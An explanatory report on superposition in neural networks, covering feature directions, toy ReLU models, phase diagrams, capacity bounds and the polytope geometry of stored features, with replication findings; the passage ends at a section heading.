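# Superposition in neural networks: the evidence on shared dimensions, polysemantic neurons, computation and feature geometry

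## Features, neurons and the four claims

In superposition, a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, had hoped to read networks neuron by neuron, but they found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is the leading explanation for this. If it is correct, a network can hold many more features than it has neurons, and examining the neurons one at a time will not reveal them.

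### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of m numbers can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space, with one axis for each number. In a two-dimensional layer, the activations (0.8, 0) form an arrow of length 0.8 along the first axis.

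Many layers apply an activation function to each coordinate separately. The most important for this subject is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (0.8, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0). A coordinate with an activation function applied to it is called a neuron.

The activation function distinguishes a layer's coordinate axes from other directions. A word embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word in a language model, has no activation function. Someone could rotate every embedding and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights, and the network would behave identically even though each coordinate now meant something different. Single coordinates of an embedding are therefore not worth studying. With a ReLU in between, the same rotation would change the network's behavior, because zeroing the negative numbers along one set of axes does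 not have the same effect as zeroing them along another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to match neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "there is a floppy ear in this part of the picture". The term is hard to define precisely. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding program has learned but no chemist has noticed. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit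 that this is slightly circular. Small test networks avoid the problem because each feature is one entry of a synthetic input. The problem remains in models trained on real data, so any claim that a language model has more features than dimensions can be no more definite than the count of its features.

### Directions, sparsity and interference

A feature direction is the vector that a feature adds to the activations when it is active. With n features of strengths x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activations are

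h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Someone with access to a layer's activations should be able to learn that the text is about tennis, that it mentions Djokovic, that it mentions Nadal, that the match was a final, that it took place in England and that the win was decisive. Each of these is a feature, and the layer holds the sum of their vectors.

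Almost every other feature is inactive for that headline, which has nothing to do with cats or algebraic geometry. This property is called sparsity. High sparsity means that p, the probability that a feature is active, is small, so k, the number of features active at once, is a small fraction of n. Some features are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (the word-sized pieces into which a model divides text).

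The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the feature directions are perpendicular. But m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions, so if the number of features, n, exceeds m, some directions must overlap. For example, suppose three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. The reading for the first feature is 1, but the readings for the other two are −0.5. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU removes them in this case because they are negative. If all three features are active at equal strength, however, their directions sum to zero, and the activations are the same as when no feature is active. Sparsity makes it rare for features to be active together. More dimensions also help, because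 the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, within a fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with m.

A feature can be read with a vector other than its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the probe vector that reads it. For example, if "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap heavily, but the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". Errors therefore come from overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. If there are as many dimensions as features, and no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, probes can be chosen to remove all of this overlap. When there are more features than dimensions, no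 set of linear probes can read every feature exactly for every combination of active features.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions. Superposition makes no sense without it, because the directions are what overlap. A feature can still depend on the input in a complicated way, as "this text is French" depends on the words. Only the step from features to activations has to be a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect linear representation. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

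Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Counterexamples to the strong form include language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature found to lack a linear direction can be counted as one it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues would rather test the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time.

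They recount an experiment on a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of feature. Linear probes for black versus white pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99 percent. Anyone who had tested only the colours would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

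Superposition requires only the weak form of the hypothesis, applied to the features under discussion. Garg and colleagues show that even this form contains two separate claims: that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear probe can recover each feature. The first can be true when the second is false, which affects how many features fit into a layer.

### Two definitions of superposition

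Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". They also gave an algebraic definition, in which a matrix W has the feature directions as its columns and the representation is in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible. This definition works only if W is limited to features that the layer represents, because a feature the network ignores has a column of zeros, which also makes WᵀW non-invertible.

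A count leaves out whether the features are of any use. One can draw ten thousand arrows in a plane, but no decoder (the procedure that reads feature values back from the activations) could do much with them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore set two conditions for a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero. And some decoder must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance ε. They measure recovery by

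R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reading) / (variance of the feature),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. Each feature in the set must reach at least 1 − ε.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently either on (1) or off (0), with probability p of being on, and the layer stores the first minus the second. The activation is 1 if only the first feature is on, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU reads the positive part as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It is wrong only when both are on, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². Dividing by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), and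 subtracting from 1 gives R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder gets an R² of exactly 0.5 however sparse the features are, so a linear probe could score poorly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues would call this non-linear superposition, and they use "linear superposition" for cases where a linear decoder is enough.

The newer definition is stricter about recovery, but Shi and colleagues note that a set with no more features than dimensions can satisfy it. The "cat" and "happy" pair does, with two overlapping but perfectly readable features in two dimensions. Each definition therefore covers cases that the other excludes. The interesting case meets both, with more features than dimensions and each feature still readable from its overlapping direction. Shi and colleagues measure it by the number of recoverable features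 per dimension, which has to exceed 1. In the one-dimensional example, this number is 2 for sparse features and a ReLU decoder, and 0 for a linear decoder under any tolerance tighter than one half.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemanticity is different from superposition, although people often use the terms interchangeably. If a layer represents features in orthogonal directions, rotating those directions away from the neuron axes can make the neurons polysemantic, but the features remain orthogonal and so are not in superposition.

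Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as an example with two features and two neurons shows. If "cat" lies along the first axis at (1, 0) and "car" along the second at (0, 1), both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves "cat" to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and "car" to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic, because each one's value, before any activation function, changes with both features. "Cat" raises both neurons, while "car" lowers the first and raises the second. But the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still perpendicular and there is no superposition. Each feature can still be read back exactly, and reversing the rotation restores the original neurons. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for a definition in terms of directions, because a rotation changes what neurons respond to but preserves dot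 products. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about large populations, where every neuron can take part in representing every input without there being more features than dimensions.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. Besides rotated perpendicular features, it lists two other possible causes. A network might represent features non-linearly, or it might memorise its data in something like a dense binary code with no meaningful features. The post does not demonstrate any of these in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial part of observed polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

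It is safer to infer polysemantic neurons from superposition than the reverse. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons must help represent several features. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to inspect, as in a word embedding.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of superposition comes partly from research on word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how embeddings represent ambiguous words. "Tie", for example, can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening, but an embedding gives it a single vector. They proved, under a simplified model of how text is generated, that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have as separate words, with weights determined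 by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words throughout Wikipedia, trained embeddings, and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With GloVe embeddings, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.91 for a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 for thirty thousand.

Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover the senses. This technique looks for a shared list of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. About 2,000 directions were enough for the whole vocabulary. They wrote that the senses lie in "linear superposition", meaning a weighted sum. The term later took on a narrower meaning that emphasizes having more features than dimensions.

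The other line of research starts from neurons. Neuroscientists were discussing cells that respond to many things as early as the 1960s, and in the 2010s researchers repeatedly found such units in artificial vision networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also reports that one layer of the network has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

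Olah and colleagues named this superposition. In the first form of the superposition hypothesis, they suggested that sharing uses fewer neurons, and that a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. The hypothesis rested on a case found by inspecting a network whose full set of features was unknown, and they presented their broader claims about features and circuits as speculative.

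### The four claims of 2022

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out to supply the missing demonstration. They knew of no earlier work that had shown superposition of features in a neural network beyond doubt. Their method was to train toy models, very small ReLU networks on synthetic data, in which they had made the features themselves and could see where each one went. Four of their key results concern whether superposition occurs and what it does:

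1. "Superposition is a real, observed phenomenon." The small networks stored more features than they had dimensions.
2. "Both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form." This concerns layers with a privileged basis, and the two kinds can appear side by side.
3. "At least some kinds of computation can be performed in superposition." The demonstration used one function, the absolute value.
4. "Superposition organizes features into geometric structures such as digons, triangles, pentagons, and tetrahedrons." A digon is a pair of features that point in opposite directions.

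They also found that a feature's storage switches abruptly between regimes as conditions such as sparsity change.

The phrases "can form" and "at least some kinds" limit the claims to existence, which one good example is enough to establish. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They thought superposition itself and the mixture of neuron types would probably carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry. They also put forward a bolder hypothesis, that the networks people use are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones.

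Four kinds of evidence bear on these claims. In toy models, researchers know every feature and can check the first claim directly, but they also chose the task and sparsity that favour superposition. Mathematical proofs set limits on how many features m dimensions can store or compute with. They don't show whether training comes close to those limits. Studies of trained vision and language models examine the networks that matter in practice, but the features are unknown. Researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Finally, researchers can derive a prediction from superposition that would be surprising if superposition were absent, and test it in a trained model.

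## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A direct way to test whether superposition occurs is to pass a set of known features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and count how many the network reconstructs. Elhage and colleagues built a very simple network to do this, and most later toy-model work on storage uses it or a close variant.

### The ReLU output model

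The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Independently of the others, each number is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of a much larger imaginary network in which every feature has its own neuron.

The network first multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

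h = Wx.

This is the sum of feature directions from the previous section, because column i of W is the direction wᵢ. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, so the network reads each feature with the same vector that it uses to store it. The bias vector b adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The narrow layer h has no activation function and therefore no neurons in this report's sense, so the experiment tests storage but not whether neurons are monosemantic or polysemantic.

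Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. It stands for the fact that some features are worth more to a task than others: a detector for floppy ears helps a great deal in telling dog breeds apart, while another feature might barely change the result. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

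### Twenty features in five dimensions

The first runs had n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. The length of wᵢ, the direction for feature i, is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. A second measure shows whether the feature shares its direction with others. It is the sum of the squared dot products between wᵢ, scaled to length 1, and every other feature's direction, and it equals 0 if wᵢ is orthogonal to all of them.

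The linear model stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. It used the bias to output the average value of each dropped feature. The ReLU model did the same when all the features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. In the sparsest runs, every feature overlapped with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

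An even smaller network, with five features and two dimensions, stored two features when they were dense, four at p = 0.2 and all five at p = 0.1. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a replication with one random seed, in which larger networks stored 16 or 17 features in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in twenty. In the five-dimensional networks, the average absolute cosine similarity between stored features was 0.33. These directions are far from perpendicular, so near-perpendicularity alone can't explain how the networks keep the features apart.

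Runs like these establish the first of the four claims, because anyone can see in W that the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of such a model.

The same runs can't show how common superposition is in the networks people use. The experimenters chose how sparse the features were, made them independent, and used a loss that rewards the network for reconstructing every feature. A language model is trained to predict text, so representing a feature lowers its loss only if the feature helps with prediction. Elhage and colleagues list the importance and sparsity of features in real models among the things they would most like to estimate.

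### Why the ReLU matters

The linear model's loss has a simple form. For normally distributed inputs it behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second is interference, and it grows with every overlap, positive or negative. Consider three equally important features in two dimensions. Dropping one of them gives a total of 1. Storing all three as arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart, brings the first sum to zero, but each dot product is −0.5 and there are six ordered pairs, so the interference is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Shortening the arrows can lower the total to 1 at best, the same as dropping a feature. In general, a linear model never achieves a lower total by storing more features than it has dimensions.

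For the ReLU model, Elhage and colleagues grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ is the sum of the loss over every possible choice of k active features. When p is small, the first two terms dominate. For example, with 20 features and p = 0.01, 82 percent of inputs have no active feature, 17 percent have one, and less than 2 percent have more than one.

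L₀ is a penalty on positive biases, since a positive bias produces a false reading when nothing is active. That leaves L₁. If the one active feature has strength 1, this term becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The two sums are the same as before except that the interference is now inside a ReLU. When only one feature is active, a negative dot product gives a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss. The three arrows at 120 degrees, which added 1.5 to the linear model's loss, add nothing here.

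A negative bias can also remove false readings caused by small positive overlaps. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, a bias of −0.1 is enough to remove the false reading. But the bias also lowers the reading of an active feature. A longer feature direction can correct for that at one strength, but not at every strength. Elhage and colleagues found negative biases in their sparsest runs, where the network stored so many features that some overlaps were positive.

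Sharing dimensions adds to the loss through L₂ and the later terms, which cover inputs with two or more active features. Interference from these features can add up, and they also distort each other's readings. Sparsity keeps these terms small.

Activation functions other than the ReLU also work. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied a version of the network with no bias whose output function raises each reading to an odd power q. Cubing, for example, suppresses interference because it turns 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves 1 unchanged. They measured how far the network can reduce the loss compared with one that always outputs zero. They proved that a linear network, or any network that stores features without overlap, can achieve a reduction of order pm at most, where p is the probability that a feature is active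 and m is the number of dimensions. With overlap and more than m^q features, the best reduction is of order p·m^q when p is below about 1/m^q. With cubing and ten dimensions, overlap makes the reduction a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors, for features active less than once in a thousand inputs. For denser features, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the size of the advantage remains open.

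### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see in the previous section's example. One dimension stores two on/off features as their difference, h = x₁ − x₂. In the notation of the ReLU output model, W = (1, −1) and the biases are zero. Suppose each feature is on with probability p = 0.05.

| Features on | Probability | h | ReLU readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
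| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

With sharing, the average error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, or 2p² in general. The network could instead give the first feature the whole dimension and drop the second. If it then always predicts that the second feature is off, it is wrong whenever that feature is on, so the average error is p = 0.05. Shi and colleagues point out that predicting the dropped feature's mean lowers the error slightly, to p(1 − p) = 0.0475. The error with sharing is still only about a tenth of that. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 without, a factor of about fifty.

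At p = 0.05, the ReLU decoder's R² is about 0.95 for each feature, against 0.5 for the best linear decoder. The linear decoder's best estimate of the first feature is 0.05 + h/2. This gives 0.55 when only the first feature is on, where the right answer is 1, and −0.45 when only the second is on, where the right answer is 0. No linear decoder can do better, because each feature contributes only half of the variance of h. The mean squared errors for the two features add up to 0.0475, the same total as representing one feature perfectly and predicting the mean of the other, so sharing the dimension does not reduce a linear decoder's total error.

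*Emergent Phases of Superposition*, by Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), extends the argument to layers of any width. If a network gives m features a dimension each and drops the others, storing one of the dropped features in the direction opposite to a stored one lowers the loss by an amount of order p, where p is the probability that a feature is active, because the network can now recover that feature. It also raises the loss, but only by an amount of order p², because the two features interfere only when both are active. A solution without superposition is therefore never the best one when features are sparse, independent and equally important.

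### When a feature is dropped, shared or given its own dimension

Importance also affects the outcome. Elhage and colleagues mapped its effect in phase diagrams, named after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They trained networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, and the second had an importance between 0.1 and 10. They varied p for both features from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination of importance and p, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then recorded whether the second feature was not learned, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself.

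They compared the results with a calculation. There are three natural ways to store two features in one dimension: keep only the first, keep only the second, or store them in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues worked out the exact loss of each one and marked which was lowest. The on/off example shows how such a diagram comes about. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it costs I·p(1 − p), dropping the first costs p(1 − p), and sharing costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheapest when I lies between

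p/(1 − 2p) and (1 − 2p)/p.

At p = 0.05 this range runs from 1/18 to 18, so the features share the dimension unless one is more than 18 times as important as the other. At p = 0.2 the range is 1/3 to 3, and at p = 1/3 it shrinks to the single point I = 1. For larger p, the dimension represents only the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues used features of varying strength, so the boundaries in their diagram differ, but it has the same three regions. In both cases, features share the dimension only when they are sparse enough.

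In the calculated diagram, the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though the loss of each arrangement varies smoothly. The trained networks also changed abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found similar regions with three features in two dimensions. For that case, they compared four arrangements and left out the one in which all three features overlap.

According to Shi and colleagues, the diagrams are weaker evidence about what is optimal than they might appear. The empirical ones show where training ended up, and the theoretical ones compare a few arrangements chosen by hand. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found an arrangement that was not among the three candidates. When the features are dense and both are important, the two directions can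 be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. Both outputs then give the average of the two features, so the network can't distinguish them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

Averaging the two features has an advantage largely because the network has no bias. Suppose that both features are always active and equally important, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outputting their average gives a total error of 1/12, while keeping one feature and reading the other as zero gives 1/3. A network with a bias could instead output the dropped feature's mean, which would also give an error of 1/12, so averaging would have no advantage in this case. McGrath also found that the loss sometimes has two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

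### Replications

Three outside groups repeated parts of the work, using their own code written from a description in an early draft, and reported the results in comments published with the paper. McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, both reproduced the basic experiments and the phase diagrams. Sachan also found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results and some of those on geometry and training. An error in one group's code is therefore unlikely to explain the basic finding.

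A later replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), found that features can appear to share dimensions when training stops too early, even if there is room for all of them. Bal trained networks with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, at seven levels of sparsity, with three runs for each setting. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so none should share. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of the features appeared to share when each was active with probability p = 0.05, and 82 percent at p = 0.01. Training for 8,000 steps removed all of the sharing and brought the loss to about zero. A sparse feature appears in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn where to put it. Researchers also expect to find superposition at high sparsity, so a study that stops training too early could report too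 much of it.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

"Shared" covers many degrees of sharing. Elhage and colleagues measure the degree with a feature's dimensionality,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is the extent to which the network stores the feature. The denominator counts how many features, including feature i itself, share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1/1 = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each of three arrows at 120 degrees has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature that the network doesn't store has D = 0.

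Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the same quantity and call it capacity. They proved that the values of D for all the features in a layer add up to at most m. The three arrows reach this limit, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. They also showed that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, D is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading WᵀWx. This is why the opposite pair has D = 1/2 and a linear R² of 1/2. It also means D can understate what a ReLU decoder recovers, which for the same pair was 95 percent of the variance.

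Bal's most crowded networks have 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01. Bal reports D values of about 0.08 for them and describes a new regime of "diffuse sharing". But Bal's formula uses wᵢ where the original has ŵᵢ, which makes D too small when the directions are longer than 1. (It also gives a dropped feature a D of 1 in some cases, so the paper lists all 160 features as having their own dimension when p = 1, which is impossible in 20 dimensions.) Multiplying by the average squared length, 1.40, gives a D of about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if all 160 shared the budget of 20 dimensions equally. The regime therefore looks like ordinary superposition with about eight features to a dimension. The loss was 0.136, whereas a network that gave 20 features their own dimensions and predicted the mean of the other 140 would have a loss of about 0.46.

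Scherlis and colleagues used the budget to work out which features get a whole dimension, which get part of one and which get nothing. If one feature's share goes up, another's has to go down. At the optimum, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature with a partial share, since otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less than this common amount, and it gets a full dimension if the last bit needed to fill that dimension would still reduce the loss by more.

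To obtain exact results they changed the task. Their network has to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all n features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. It computes something with the features, whereas the ReLU output model only stores them. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

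The first sum again penalizes representing features badly, and the second again penalizes interference. Their relative weight depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of xᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is high for sparse features, which are usually near zero and occasionally large, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. High kurtosis makes interference matter less relative to representing the features well.

The solution divides features by importance. There is a threshold λ, which depends on how many dimensions are available. For κ above 3:

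- A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is at least λ.
- It gets nothing if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(κ − 1).
- In between, its share rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

If κ is 3 or less, no feature needs to share a dimension. Each small increase in a feature's capacity helps at least as much as the one before, so splitting a dimension between features brings no gain. The m most important features therefore get one dimension each, and the rest get none.

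If features are active with probability p and their active values are spread evenly around zero, their kurtosis κ is 9/(5p). They can share dimensions only if κ is above 3, which means p must be below 0.6. At p = 0.5, κ is 3.6 and only features with importance between 0.77λ and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.05, κ is 36 and the range widens to between 0.06λ and λ.

Scherlis and colleagues then trained networks with several activation functions, on their own task and on that of Elhage and colleagues. On both tasks, dense features jumped from no dimension to a whole one, while sparse features had a region in which they shared dimensions. But the details depended on the task. With six features and three dimensions, their theory gives a feature its own dimension at any sparsity if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others. In the ReLU output model, features still shared dimensions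 when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. That model also had a large region in which D stayed close to 1/2, the value for opposite pairs, while in the quadratic model D changed smoothly. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is also a result about the quadratic model and may not apply to the ReLU output model.

### Partial and full representation

Guo and colleagues studied the ReLU output model at a much larger scale than these tiny networks. They used n = 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active on a typical input, and varied the number of dimensions. They counted the stored features with the ratio (Σ|wᵢ|²)²/Σ|wᵢ|⁴, which equals r when r features have vectors wᵢ of the same nonzero length and the rest have zero vectors.

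In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the layer, the network stored more features until it stored all of them, which they call full representation. The layer always stored more features than it had dimensions, so both regimes are forms of superposition. The number of stored features per dimension was highest around the point where the network first stored them all.

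The transition comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same however wide the layer is. Storing it adds interference, which gets smaller as the layer gets wider because the directions overlap less. Full representation becomes worthwhile at a critical width that grows as

m* ~ k log(n/k),

where k is the average number of active features, np. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives about 265 dimensions, apart from a constant factor. The derivation treats interference as random Gaussian noise and assumes that k is much larger than 1 and much smaller than n. Trained networks followed the predicted scaling. The most crowded networks in Bal's replication are too small for the formula to be reliable, but they fit it as well: with 1.6 of 160 features active on average, it gives a critical width of about 7, and 20 dimensions were enough to store every feature.

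Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on the width m. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, and it grows roughly as k² and falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

Real features are not equally common, so Guo and colleagues also let the probabilities follow a power law. Rare features were then the last to be stored, which raised the critical width. The loss was lower than with equal probabilities because the common features took up more of the space and had less interference. These results cover mostly independent features with moderate differences in frequency. Predicting the critical width of a language model would also require n and k, which are unknown. Guo and colleagues suggest instead using the way a model's loss changes with its width to estimate how many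 features natural language has.

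## The shapes that features form in small networks

A feature's dimensionality D measures how much of a dimension it has to itself, but not which features share that dimension or at what angles. The fourth claim of 2022 is about those angles. Elhage and colleagues found that when all the features were alike, the features formed a few regular shapes.

### Five fractions and five shapes

The main experiment used the ReLU output model with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, and varied p. Elhage and colleagues first measured the average number of dimensions per stored feature, m/Σ|wᵢ|², where the sum roughly counts the stored features. As the features became sparser, this ratio fell unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsities, at 1/2, where the features formed opposite pairs. The exact values of n and m matter little because, once n is much larger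 than m, adding features changes nothing and doubling m doubles the number of stored features.

They then plotted D for each feature separately. Apart from the dropped features at 0, the values clustered at five fractions. To see what the fractions meant, they drew graphs that joined any two features with overlapping directions. The graphs fell apart into small groups, and each fraction matched a shape:

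| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. The average stayed at 1, but no cluster appeared there. Elhage and colleagues think this is because the network has no reason to single out individual features when features are dense, so it stores 30 arbitrary mixtures of them.

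Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, as it must be if the features in a shape are all alike and use up the whole budget of dimensions. The pentagon shows how this follows from the formula for D. Take five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.309, and two more distant features at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.809. The denominator of D is the sum of the squared dot products, including the feature's product with itself:

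1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × (−0.809)² = 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5.

The numerator is 1, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Making all five directions longer by the same factor doesn't change this.

The pentagon also has the least total overlap possible for five directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues explain that for n features with directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different features, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions this minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it with 1.5 for each feature. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the condition that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the directions cover every part of the space equally. The triangle and the tetrahedron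 also meet the stricter condition that all overlaps are the same size.

The OpenAI group's replication included the clusters of D, and Sachan's included the plot of the average. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, later added that the shapes are often cleaner with more features competing for space and longer training.

### Features as repelling charges

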